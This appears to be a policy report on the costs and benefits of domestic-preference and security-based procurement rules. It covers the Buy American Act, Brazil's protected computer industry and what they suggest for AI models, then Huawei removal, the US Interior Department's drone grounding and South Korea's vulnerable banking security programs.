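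*Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure* (Currier, 2025) uses data on almost all state highway auctions from 2002 to 2024 and estimates that an additional bidder lowers prices by 10 per cent. About a third of the contracts had only one or two bidders. A government that saved 1.5 per cent through a well-chosen preference would therefore lose much more than that if the preference drove away one bidder.

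*Affirmative Action as a Cost Cutting Tool in Procurement Markets* also provides evidence for the saving that McAfee and McMillan predicted. It looked at purchases in Virginia, where officials could choose a disadvantaged business over the cheapest bidder but usually did so only when the two bids were close. The study estimated that a stronger preference would cut spending by roughly 12 per cent, because large, low-cost sellers would have to bid lower. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the bids, as Virginia had not tried the stronger policy. It also depends on the gap in costs between sellers, which the study found to be large.

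### The Buy American Act today

In 1989 the Buy American Act ordinarily gave domestic bidders a preference of 6 per cent, or 12 per cent if they were small businesses. The current purchasing rules, in *FAR Overhaul*, add 20 per cent to the lowest foreign bid when the lowest domestic bidder is a large business and 30 per cent when it is a small one. If the domestic price is no higher than the adjusted foreign bid, the domestic firm wins.

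To count as domestic, a manufactured product must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65 per cent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 per cent for products delivered from 2029. A component of unknown origin counts as foreign. For products made mainly of iron or steel, foreign iron and steel must be less than 5 per cent of the component cost.

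These tests have several exceptions. Most ready-made commercial products only have to be made in the United States, wherever their components come from, and commercial information technology is fully exempt. Officials can also buy foreign goods that American firms do not produce in sufficient quantity or quality, and a standing list of these goods includes bananas, cobra venom and natural rubber.

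Until 2030, a product that narrowly misses the content threshold can also get the preference if no domestic product is available at a reasonable price. For example, the lowest foreign bid might be 100, for a product with few American components, while an American-made product with 58 per cent American components costs 112. The buyer can count the lower bid as 120 for comparison, treat the American-made product as domestic and buy it for 112.

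Trade agreements waive the preference for many larger purchases from partner countries. US commitments under the WTO agreement cover more than $280 billion of federal purchases a year, according to President Trump's September memorandum on Canadian goods, as reported in *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement* (Edwards, 2026).

The rules may soon become stricter. Washington Technology's *FAR Overhaul final rules stall as OMB weighs changes* (2026) reported in April that the White House budget office might want to change the content thresholds. An executive order in March directed agencies that run government-wide contracts to check suppliers' claims of American origin and refer false claims to the Justice Department.

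### The cost of each job

If the preference makes a foreign firm bid lower on a contract, it may cost the government nothing there, but the Act also keeps many imports out. *The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) estimates the Act's effect on the whole economy.

Bombardini and colleagues first had to find out how much the government imports. Customs records do not show who ends up using a product, so standard economic tables are built on the assumption that the government imports the same share of each kind of good as everyone else. This assumption hides the difference that the Act is supposed to make. The researchers instead used federal contract records from 2001 onwards, which list the supplier of each purchase. In 2014, imports made up 2.8 per cent of the government's manufactured goods, compared with 27.6 per cent in the economy as a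 whole.

The Act is only one possible reason for the gap. Foreign firms may find American paperwork difficult, or officials may prefer suppliers they know. To separate these causes, the researchers looked at goods that the US government bought for use in Europe, where the Act does not apply. Even there it bought less from European firms than private customers did. In their most cautious estimate, causes other than the Act accounted for about half of the gap and the Act for the rest.

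They then built a model of trade between American regions and the rest of the world and used it to calculate what would happen if the government removed or tightened the rules.

| Rule | Manufacturing jobs it supports | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign products, if the Act explains the whole gap | About 100,000 | $132,100–137,700 |
| Limits on foreign products, if it explains about half | Just over 50,000 | $111,500–132,300 |
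| Raising required American components from 50 to 75 per cent | 41,300 more | $154,000–237,800 |

The cost per job is the loss to Americans' living standards, expressed in money, divided by the number of jobs. The total loss is about $13 billion or $14 billion on the broadest estimate. The cost per job is well above what a typical American factory worker earns.

Stricter component rules cost more per job because they protect industries that spend less of their revenue on workers, and because they raise costs in the regions that sell most to the government, which makes public purchases more expensive. In 2014 the component limits affected only one industry, computers and electronics. That is surprising because commercial information technology is exempt, though other restrictions on computer purchases may explain part of it. The result still suggests that component rules first affect industries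 with the most international supply chains, and AI systems depend on very international ones.

These estimates come from a model. The government has never repealed the Act, so nobody has observed how many jobs would be lost without it. The estimates are lower than Hufbauer and Jung's earlier figure of over $250,000 per job, which used the standard economic tables. Bombardini and colleagues' figures are probably better because they are based on what the government actually bought.

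### Resilience and lost skills

Supporters of the Act can reply that it has benefits besides jobs. A country that makes its own goods can keep buying them during a war or an export ban, and the cost per job doesn't include this benefit.

This benefit can be thought of as insurance. Suppose a ministry spends $100 million a year on a product and pays 15 per cent extra to buy it at home. The extra $15 million is worth paying if there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing foreign supplies and losing them would cause more than $300 million of damage. But nobody knows the real probability, and people who want protection have a reason to exaggerate it.

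The US government has written this argument into its purchasing rules. *FAR Buy American Act Final Rule Prepublication* describes a larger price preference for products critical to American supply chains, but the list of critical products in the current rules is empty. For military suppliers, the government has relied more on restrictions. Renshaw (2026) reported in *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* that an executive order of July 2026 is meant to make it harder for defence contractors to buy critical minerals and other materials from prohibited foreign suppliers.

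Domestic production can also be fragile. In 2022 the United States made nearly all of its own infant formula, partly because tariffs and labelling rules kept imports out. When one large factory in Michigan closed over possible contamination, shops across the country ran short, and the government flew in formula from abroad. A stockpile or a second supplier in an allied country can protect against shortages better than a single domestic factory.

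Lost skills are a harder objection to answer. If a shipyard closes, its welders find other work, and a government that later needs ships cannot easily hire them back. Bombardini and colleagues did let industries in their model become more productive as they employed more people, but this hardly changed their results. The Act does not particularly protect the industries that gain most from being large. When they shifted the model's protection towards those industries, Americans gained only $3.69 each, and 13,700 jobs disappeared.

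However, their model leaves out the added difficulty of rebuilding an industry once it is lost. Supporters could fairly say that it misses the shipyard problem. But they should then name the skills that would be hard to recover, since the Act covers desks and paper as well as ships.

### Protecting an infant industry

Brazil's government wanted to create skills the country did not yet have. The usual justification is the infant-industry argument. A new industry has high costs because its workers lack experience, so foreign firms can undersell it before it can improve. If the government protects it for a while, its costs fall, and eventually it can compete without help.

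The industry's later benefits must repay what customers lost while they waited, so survival alone is not enough. Suppose protection costs buyers $100 million a year for eight years. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the country needs benefits of about $48 million a year afterwards, forever, to break even. If the domestic firms only match the world price, buyers save nothing, and the benefits have to come from other sources, such as profits, wages or knowledge that other industries can use.

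A firm that expects large profits later could borrow to cover its early losses. The case for protection is therefore strongest when banks will not lend to such firms, or when other companies get much of the benefit, for instance by hiring engineers the first firm trained.

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian firms. IBM and Burroughs, another American manufacturer, could still make large mainframes in the country, but foreign companies could not make microcomputers there. The government also required Brazilian manufacturers to use domestic components, many of which cost two to five times the international price.

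Brazilian firms made about 600 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 180,000 in 1986. Most were copies of American designs, at first several older systems and later mainly the IBM PC. Ten companies made about 80 per cent of legal sales.

Many customers avoided the protected machines. By one estimate, smuggled computers made up 65 per cent of the PC market by 1991. Inspectors could raid large companies and government offices, which therefore could not easily buy smuggled machines and bore most of the policy's cost.

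### How far Brazilian computers lagged

Comparing computer prices between countries is difficult because the computers differ. A Brazilian machine that costs the same as an American one may have half the memory. To account for this, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, used hedonic pricing, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature adds to the price. Their 1993 working paper of the same title explains the calculations in more detail.

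They collected prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* printed between 1984 and 1992. They then fitted an equation of this kind:

ln(price) = constant + effect of the quarter + b₁ × ln(memory) + b₂ × ln(disk size) + other features.

The estimate for b₁ was 0.361. Since 2 to the power of 0.361 is about 1.28, a computer with twice the memory cost about 28 per cent more, other things being equal. If a new model had twice the memory and cost 28 per cent more than the old one, its quality-adjusted price was unchanged. The quarterly effects measure how fast prices fell after accounting for such improvements.

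Luzio and Greenstein compared the results with those of a similar study of American computers. In 1984 the average Brazilian machine would have cost 53 per cent as much in the United States, so Brazilian buyers were paying almost 90 per cent extra. The gap appeared much smaller by 1988, but Brazil's official exchange rate distorted some of the later comparisons.

Brazilian computers improved rapidly, though more slowly than foreign ones. In 1985 they offered the same value for money as American computers had in mid-1981. Over the whole period they were three to five years behind the international frontier.

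To estimate the loss to buyers, Luzio and Greenstein asked what would have happened if Brazilians could have bought at American prices. In 1985, for example, they spent $384 million on legal microcomputers, and American prices were about 37 per cent lower. Buyers would have saved $141 million on the same machines. They would also have bought more of them, because in the researchers' model a 10 per cent fall in price raises sales by about 15 per cent. This brings the total loss for the year to

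0.367 × 384 × (1 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.367) = $180 million.

The working paper put buyers' losses for 1984 to 1988 at 33 per cent of spending on legal machines, while the published article put them at nearly 20 per cent. Neither figure includes the harm to businesses that had to work with older computers or subtracts the protected firms' profits. Luzio and Greenstein could not measure those profits but expected them to be smaller than the buyers' losses.

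Fernando Collor promised in his 1989 election campaign to end protection of the computer market, and began doing so after he became president in March 1990. Customers postponed purchases, and Brazilian firms slashed prices and dropped their worst products. The quarterly fall in quality-adjusted dollar prices went from 4.6 to 15 per cent. Part of this change came from exchange rates, since in Brazilian currency, after inflation, the quarterly fall went only from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. The surviving firms could evidently have done better while they were protected.

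### What Brazil got for the money

Brazil's policy did create a computer industry. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* described Brazil in the late 1980s as one of the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits the government with persuading Brazilian banks and industrial groups to invest in computing, developing local technical skills, and limiting the influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade.

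The greatest success was in banking technology. Brazil's inflation reached about 80 per cent a month in early 1990, or roughly 2 per cent a day, so a cheque that took three days to clear lost almost 6 per cent of its value. Brazilian banks therefore needed fast electronic payments far more than banks in most other countries did. The bank Itaú had set up a computer company, Itautec, in 1979, and other Brazilian firms also made cash machines and branch systems. One of them, Procomp, was good enough that the American cash-machine maker Diebold bought it in 1999.

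It is hard to know how much of this depended on the market reserve. Inflation would have made banks want fast payments anyway, and Brazilian engineers could have written the software for cheaper imported computers. But the reserve probably gave the engineers more experience with hardware, and it gave the banks a reason to invest in local suppliers.

The policy failed by its own standard in personal computers, because the industry could not compete once protection ended. Several firms declined quickly and many engineers lost their jobs. Some of those who remained became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. Exporters had complained that the policy made it hard to get computer-controlled machine tools, so protecting one industry had held back others that were already competitive.

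### Computers and AI models

AI also improves quickly, so waiting for domestic firms to catch up is expensive. If the price of a given ability halved every year, a buyer whose domestic suppliers were three years behind would pay eight times the world price for it. Brazil's computer makers kept improving but stayed behind because their foreign rivals were improving too. A government that protects its AI developers should therefore compare their models with the best foreign ones, since improvement over last year's model is weak evidence that the policy is working.

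AI developers learn by doing, much as computer makers did. Engineers who have run a large training job know how to recover when chips fail halfway through, and they take that knowledge with them to other companies. South Korea is paying for its teams to gain this experience and lets them use American chips, which avoids Brazil's mistake of forcing manufacturers to buy poor domestic components. China's rule for state-funded data centres is closer to Brazil's policy, although American export controls give China a better reason for it.

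A manufacturer has to build every computer, but a developer can copy an AI model's weights for almost nothing. Most of the cost of a new model is in training it. If training costs $300 million, that is $300 per user with a million users and $10 per user with 30 million, excluding the cost of running the model. A protected market in a small country may have too few customers to spread that cost across, however much the country's engineers learn.

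The price preference also does nothing to help domestic models compete with free foreign weights, because adding 20 per cent to a price of zero leaves it at zero. The preference can only affect what the buyer pays for servers and support, which a domestic company may already be supplying. GSA's introductory prices cause a similar problem, since adding 20 per cent to a $1 offer raises it only to $1.20. A government that wants to favour domestic models in such a market would need quality points, subsidies or a ban.

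A ban on foreign models is easier to evade than a ban on foreign computers, because an office worker who dislikes the approved product can open a foreign chatbot on a phone. The worker may then paste in confidential documents that a properly managed foreign service would have protected. A ban that leaves staff with a much worse tool could therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

Open weights make it cheaper to protect against a loss of supply. An agency can store a foreign model on its own machines and keep using it if the developer stops publishing, although the stored copy gradually becomes outdated. Brazilian companies had no free backup of this kind, because a spare computer for every employee would have cost money. But they learned a good deal by taking American machines apart and working out how to build their own. An engineer who downloads a finished model learns how to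 run it and perhaps fine-tune it, but very little about how to train the next one.

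## Earlier rules made for security: Huawei equipment, Chinese drones and Korean banking software

The Buy American Act and Brazil's market reserve were mainly meant to support industry, so economists could judge them by prices and jobs. Other rules were meant to make systems safer. The United States and Britain ordered phone companies to remove Chinese network equipment, the US Interior Department grounded its Chinese drones, and South Korea made online banking depend on a national cipher and special security programs. Auditors and researchers have measured much of what these rules cost but have less often checked whether they improved security.

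### Replacing Huawei and ZTE in rural America

Huawei and ZTE, two equipment makers from Shenzhen, sold little to America's largest phone companies, but many small rural ones bought their equipment because it was cheap. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy on traffic or shut networks down. Some of it stood near missile bases, and in 2022 CNN reported that the FBI believed such equipment could capture and disrupt military communications, although it was unclear whether anyone had used it to do so.

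In 2020 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, to pay small companies to replace the equipment. The programme, known as "rip and replace", requires removal, as the DeepSeek order does, but here the government pays for the replacement.

The first budget was far too small. In September 2020 the companies estimated that the work would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. After they submitted detailed applications, the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could at first offer most applicants only about 40 per cent of their approved costs, so many were reluctant to start work they might not be able to finish. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

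Most companies then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 projects, or 42 per cent. Progress was probably less sudden than Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) suggested when it compared this with 13 projects in December 2025. The outlet's earlier article, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, had described those 13 as participants that had started the closeout process, the paperwork that follows completion. By June, 22 had started it.

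The FCC gave 26 companies more time. In the latest progress updates, 35 per cent of companies reported trouble getting equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier. About 15 per cent reported a shortage of workers, 15 per cent bad weather and 11 per cent problems with permits or access to sites. Companies stop sending updates when they finish, so the percentages may be rising partly because the hardest projects are left.

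The FCC repaid its loan on 4 September, helped by a June auction of radio frequencies (FCC, 2026). Winning bids totalled $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The public still bore the cost, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else. The final bill is not yet known, but by the end of May the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 per cent of the approved costs.

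The FCC set administrative goals for the programme and measures its performance against them. For example, FCC staff start reviewing a claim within 1.73 days on average, and less than 0.1 per cent of the money has gone on improper payments. The FCC does not measure whether the networks have become harder to attack.

Removing Huawei equipment ends the risk that the company could send a harmful update to a base station, but the Chinese government has other ways into American networks. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers working for it had broken into several large phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and stolen call records. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, has exploited old flaws in routers from the American company Cisco that network operators had failed to patch. Removing Huawei equipment may still be justified, but the money spent on it did not fix those routers.

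### Britain's inspection centre

Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products before it banned them. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held British security clearances. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber-security official supervised their work and published a report each year.

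The inspectors searched Huawei's source code for flaws and studied how Huawei developed and maintained its software. They also tried to confirm that the same code was running in British networks, by compiling it and checking that the result matched the software on the equipment. For years they could not do this reliably, because Huawei's process for building software was too complicated and inconsistent. Finding no flaws in the source code would therefore not have proved that the installed software had none.

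The board's 2019 report described common programming faults. One product for mobile base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in four different versions. Engineers have to find and repair every copy affected by a flaw in OpenSSL, and they can easily miss one. About 11 per cent of the code's direct calls to memory-copying functions were to unsafe versions, which do not check that the data fits into the space set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes take control of the machine by sending too much data.

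The next report, published in 2020, described critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed broadband lines. British operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. The inspectors found more flaws in 2019 than in 2018, partly because their methods had improved.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. They were still dangerous, because Russian or criminal hackers could exploit badly written code as easily as Chinese hackers could. The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance that the risks could be managed in the long term.

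These faults did not lead directly to the ban. In January 2020, well after the 2019 report was published, the government decided to allow Huawei equipment to stay in the network, but barred it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. Then in May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that British inspectors could no longer expect to manage the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

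The Trump administration and many members of Parliament had pressed for a ban, so politics probably mattered too. But the government's official reason was that American sanctions had made Huawei's future products harder to trust. The government estimated that its January and July decisions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

The inspection centre was expensive and slow, but it found flaws that Huawei could then fix. The main weakness of its findings as evidence for a ban is that they cover only one supplier. Nobody has published a comparable inspection of the code of Ericsson or Nokia, the companies that mostly replaced Huawei. Their engineering may well be better, but the British reports cannot establish that. American tests of AI models have at least included both American and Chinese models.

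### Dependence on two suppliers

In November 2020 the British government acknowledged that removing Huawei would leave the country's mobile networks dependent on Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. BT, the largest operator, had already chosen those two to replace Huawei.

A common measure of vendor concentration is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. In a hypothetical market divided equally among three suppliers, the total is about 3,333. If one leaves and the other two split its sales equally, the total rises to 5,000.

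The government set aside £250 million to attract other suppliers. It also aimed for open networks, which let an operator combine parts from several makers, to carry 35 per cent of mobile traffic by 2030. Vodafone picked Samsung and others for 2,500 sites. But in 2025, after Vodafone merged its British business with a rival, the combined company gave contracts worth £2 billion to Ericsson and Nokia, and no third large supplier has yet established itself.

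Removing Huawei and ZTE could hardly change the United States market, because they had so little of it. The largest recent shift, which had another cause, came in 2023, when AT&T gave Ericsson a contract worth up to $14 billion, mostly at Nokia's expense. The exclusion did prevent two of the world's five big makers of mobile network equipment from bidding. It shifted sales to other foreign companies and did not produce a major American maker. The American makers Lucent and Motorola had left the business years earlier, and much of what remained of both ended up in Nokia.

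A fault at a shared supplier had already disrupted service in Britain in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off data for the operator O2 for most of a day. More than 30 million people were affected. The fault also cut off SoftBank customers in Japan that day. No hostile government was involved, and a rule about suppliers' country of origin would not have prevented the failure.

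The effect on prices is uncertain. In 2019 the consultancy Oxford Economics predicted that excluding a major supplier would raise the cost of building 5G networks by 8 to 29 per cent, depending on the country. Huawei paid for the study, and nobody seems to have checked the prediction against what operators later paid.

### The Interior Department's grounded drones

The Interior Department, which manages 500 million acres of American public land, has used drones to map fires, count birds and inspect dams. In October 2019 it told its staff to stop all drone flights except in emergencies. An order in January 2020 limited the grounding to drones that were made by companies from adversary countries or contained certain parts made there, but that still included the department's whole fleet.

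The Department of the Interior's *Important Update on Secretary's Order 3379 and Blue Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) quotes the order's purpose, to "better ensure the cybersecurity and supply of American technology". The order therefore had both a security aim and an industrial one. The security concern was that drones could send pictures or flight records to China.

The department had already tried a milder solution. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the world market, made versions of two drones with software adapted to the department's security requirements. International Fire Fighter's *DOI makes it official*, quoting the broadcaster NPR, reports that the department tested these drones for 15 months and recommended them in July 2019. It grounded them three months later. In May 2021 another internal review concluded that the existing precautions were sufficient. Most of the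 land is open to the public and far from places that matter to national security, so a foreign government would learn little from the pictures. The grounding nevertheless lasted until October 2022.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects on the department's four most active drone users. The table uses flight records from GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024), from which the totals are calculated. Each year ends in September, so 2019 is the last year before the grounding.

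| Flights by | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 3,643 | 1,095 | 528 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 1,340 | 192 | 689 |
| National Park Service | 588 | 350 | 789 |
| Geological Survey | 3,170 | 755 | 1,649 |
| Total | 8,741 | 2,392 | 3,655 |

The total fell by 73 per cent in the first year. GAO warned that other causes may have affected the figures, as the pandemic surely did in 2020. But by 2023, when pandemic restrictions were over and staff could fly the old drones again, the total was still only 42 per cent of what it had been. The drones were wearing out, and the department could not replace them quickly enough.

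Approved drones were much more expensive. The department paid an average of about $2,600 per drone from 2017 to 2020, in 2023 prices, and over $15,000 in 2023. Part of this increase may reflect a different mix of models. A closer comparison is between two similar drones fully equipped for lighting controlled fires. One cost about $52,000 in 2019, and the other, which complied with the rules except for one component, cost about $86,000 in 2024. Some of that 65 per cent increase was inflation.

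Price alone does not explain the shortage. The four bureaus bought 692 drones from 2017 to 2019. Replacing them would cost about $10.5 million at the 2023 price, compared with $1.8 million at the old price. If a drone lasts four years, the difference is a little over $2 million a year. That is not much for a whole department, but it can be a lot for a single wildlife refuge.

Officials told GAO that the approved drones also could not carry some specialised sensors, and that early test models crashed because of propeller faults. By early 2024 the department had found more reliable models, but deliveries could take six months. In March 2024 the National Park Service ordered drones for fire work and expected them in October, when most of the fire season would be over.

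### Fires, helicopters and the fear of another ban

The order exempted fire fighting from the start, but it also stopped the department from buying new drones. DroneXL (2020) reported on a leaked internal memo about 17 devices that drop small burning capsules from a drone. Crews use them to start controlled fires, which burn away dry plants before a wildfire can reach them. The department did not buy them, and instead lit some fires from crewed aircraft and did not light others. According to the memo, this "directly transfers risk to firefighters". The department replied that the order addressed serious concerns from classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

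Four years later, the Bureau of Land Management and the Park Service told GAO much the same, saying they had shifted some fire-lighting to helicopters because they had too few drones. Lighting a fire from a helicopter requires three people to fly close to the ground, sometimes in smoke, whereas a drone carries nobody. GAO did not count accidents, injuries or acres burned resulting from the change, so the added danger is plausible but unmeasured.

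Other work shrank or stopped. In Wisconsin, the Fish and Wildlife Service had used drones to survey the habitat of an endangered butterfly. Without them, two employees spent three months surveying it on foot, and an official said drones would have covered nine times the area. The Park Service lost data on the world's most endangered sea turtle.

Uncertainty about future rules also discouraged investment in drones. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 allowed the department to buy Chinese drones for firefighting and rescue, but an official told GAO that the department was reluctant to do so in case a later law banned their use. Some Geological Survey offices had also lost interest in expensive drones and trained pilots because another order might ground them.

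By 2025 the replacements had improved. In May a ranger in Nevada used the Skydio X10-Z, an American drone, to find a lost person in a steep canyon at night and guide him out, according to the trade site Sensors and Systems. The Bureau of Land Management's law enforcement staff now use that model nationwide. A domestic product that was unsuitable in 2020 may be good enough five years later, at least for some jobs and for buyers who can afford it.

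### From Chinese drones to all foreign drones

The 2023 act extended the restrictions to the rest of the federal government. It banned agencies from buying drones from listed Chinese makers and certain others, and since December 2025 it has generally banned them from flying the ones they own.

On 22 December 2025 the FCC went further and added every new foreign-made drone model, and important foreign-made components, to its list of equipment that threatens national security. A new model with a radio needs FCC approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get that approval. The change affects private buyers such as farmers and photographers as well as public buyers. People can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can keep selling models the FCC had already approved.

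In January 2026 the FCC exempted, until the start of 2027, drones that the Defense Department had cleared and drones that meet the Buy American Act's domestic-content test. The drone rules began with adversary countries and expanded to all foreign makers, whereas GSA retreated from its ban on foreign AI components. A new French drone without an exemption now faces the same barrier as a Chinese one, which is hard to justify by the fear of Chinese spying.

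American factories are far from able to replace DJI. One industry estimate in 2025 put their total capacity at no more than 100,000 drones a year, while Ukraine was making millions. In December 2025 the Defense Department announced a $1.1 billion programme to buy cheap attack drones. It planned to start with 30,000 at about $5,000 each and end with 150,000 at about $2,300. Such large orders could lower the price of motors and batteries for everyone, but single-use attack drones are of little use for work such as wildlife surveys.

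Buying American drones avoids the risk of Chinese software, but the drones can still depend on Chinese parts, which lets China interrupt their supply. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio over its sales to Taiwan, and the company lost its battery supplier. For several months it had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

### A Korean cipher for Korean banks

South Korea's rule began as a reasonable response to an American restriction. In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of encryption in software that American companies could export. Web browsers sold abroad used encryption keys of only 40 bits, and later 56. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a machine that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in less than 20 minutes. The same machine would need far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

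A Korean government agency therefore developed SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key, in 1998. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) describes it as a by-product of the American limits. Later researchers add that the government also wanted to protect domestic industry and encourage research on encryption. The rule specified the technology but not the supplier's nationality. Foreign companies could write software that used SEED, but few had a reason to do so for one country, and Korean firms supplied most of the programs.

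Browsers did not support SEED, so customers had to install an extra program. Banks built it with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run software on the user's computer but worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. The United States relaxed its export limits in 2000, and browsers worldwide soon had strong encryption. By then, Korean law, banks and software firms had adapted to the national system. In 2006, after a theft from an online account, regulators also required programs to block intruders and keyloggers, which record what a person types.

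Kim and colleagues compared Korean banks with two in Britain and one in the United States. The Korean banks had more security features but were not clearly safer. In one case, two hackers stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts by recording passwords, which also gave them access to the customers' digital certificates. Among 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banks, 70 per cent preferred the foreign ones. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean ones, 14 gave feeling more secure as their main reason.

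In 2015, the year Microsoft began to abandon ActiveX, the government dropped the legal duty to install the programs, but most banks went on requiring them. Software firms rebuilt the programs so that each one runs permanently in the background and accepts instructions from web pages. This bypasses the sandbox, the barrier modern browsers put between a web page and the rest of the computer.

### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

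North Korean hackers exploited several of these programs in 2023, which prompted the most thorough study of them so far. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025) examined seven programs that South Korea's main banks require. They observed how the programs responded to web pages, reverse-engineered the code, and used automated tools to send large amounts of malformed data to trigger failures. They found 19 vulnerabilities, at least one in every program.

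Some of the flaws came from the basic design. An anti-keylogger program captures each keystroke before other software can see it, encrypts it and passes it to the bank's web page. But the program trusted web pages too much. A hostile page could request the same service with an encryption key known to the attacker, who could then read everything the user typed, even in other applications.

Another flaw involved certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Each of the seven programs adds its maker to the computer's list of authorities trusted to issue certificates. One maker had hidden its secret signing key inside its program. The researchers extracted the key and used it to make a false certificate for google.com, which a computer with the program would accept. Uninstalling the program usually did not solve the problem, because the maker stayed on the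 list.

The most serious attack combined two flaws in a program that manages customers' certificates. It worked in three steps:

1. A hostile web page asked the program to encrypt a small piece of malware.
2. The page told the program to download the encrypted file as if it were a bank's logo. The program checked logos for a valid signature, but files of 256 bytes or less got past the check.
3. The page asked the program to decrypt the file and save it in the folder of software that Windows starts automatically.

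The user only had to visit the page. Such an attack normally requires a rare and valuable flaw in the browser, but the security program let attackers bypass the browser's defences.

The researchers surveyed 400 people whose ages and sexes matched those of Korean internet users. Of the 378 who used online banking, 97 per cent had installed such software and the rest were unsure. Fifty-nine per cent of all respondents did not understand what it did. The researchers also checked the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs on each, with 24 on one. Twenty-seven volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier. Most of the volunteers were men in their twenties, so these results may not hold for the whole country.

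Old versions remain in circulation partly because each bank distributes the software itself. One insurance company was still offering a February 2019 version of one program, while a public agency offered a version from August 2023. Palant (2023), in *South Korea's online security dead end*, found that the programs' makers used development tools about 15 years old, and that one program contained a library more than a decade and 50 releases out of date. British inspectors had made similar complaints about Huawei.

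A captive market gives suppliers little reason to improve their software. When Yun and colleagues reported a flaw, one firm blocked only the address used in their demonstration, so an attacker could have used any other. It fixed the flaw properly after they complained. Firms could only make some design flaws harder to exploit, because a full fix would have required every bank to change its website at the same time.

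The damage from real attacks is harder to establish. Yun and colleagues write that the North Korean attacks of 2023 compromised 61 institutions and over 10 million computers. They probably misread the second figure, which counts the computers the hackers might have reached. According to Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking*, South Korea's intelligence service estimated that one of the vulnerable programs was installed on more than 10 million computers.

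In September 2025 the government planned to restrict some of this software and end what officials called the country's "Galapagos" security environment, according to Asia Business Daily. A year later, nine of 19 banks still required customers to install security programs, according to figures a legislator presented to parliament in October 2026. 임 (2026), in *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로*, reports that the head of the financial regulator promised to discuss reforms with other agencies. The legislator also disclosed 22 vulnerabilities on servers connected with one such program at a bank that hackers had recently attacked. Nobody has confirmed that the vulnerabilities caused the breach.

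### Whether anyone measured security

In each case the government had a real danger in mind, and the remedy created or worsened another one.

| Rule | Danger it reduced | Danger it added | Measurement of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| US replacement of Huawei and ZTE | Chinese access to rural networks | Fewer suppliers to turn to | None published; the FCC counts payments and finished projects |
| British removal of Huawei | Reliance on equipment that inspectors could not vouch for | Dependence on two suppliers | Detailed inspections before removal, but only of Huawei |
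| Interior Department's drone order | Possible leaks of pictures and flight data | More flights with people on board, less data | Internal reviews found little risk; nobody counted accidents |
| Korean cipher and banking programs | Weak exported encryption in the 1990s | Exploitable programs on most computers | Independent tests years later, with no earlier baseline |

The dangers these rules removed were mostly espionage and sabotage, which are rare and secret, so a government can always claim that a rule prevented an attack nobody saw. The rules also added more ordinary dangers, such as helicopter flights and outdated software libraries. These are easier to count, so comparing only visible harm would be unfair to the rules. But the Interior Department could at least have recorded how many drone flights it replaced with helicopter flights and how many accidents followed.

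The Korean cipher was better than the encryption in exported browsers for only a year or two, but the programs built around it have lasted more than two decades. A rule that required a result, such as encryption with a key of at least 128 bits, would have let banks switch to ordinary browsers in 2000. Britain's inspectors could revise their judgement every year. The Interior Department's reviewers also revised theirs, though the department took another 17 months to act on the change.

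Better measurements are still possible. American phone companies are finishing their replacements at different times, so the FCC could compare break-ins and outages at those that have finished and those that have not. Well-run companies probably finish first, and the comparison would have to account for that. South Korea's regulator could compare fraud losses at the nine banks that require the programs with losses at the ten that do not. That comparison would probably understate any difference, because many customers of the ten banks already have the programs from another bank or a government website.
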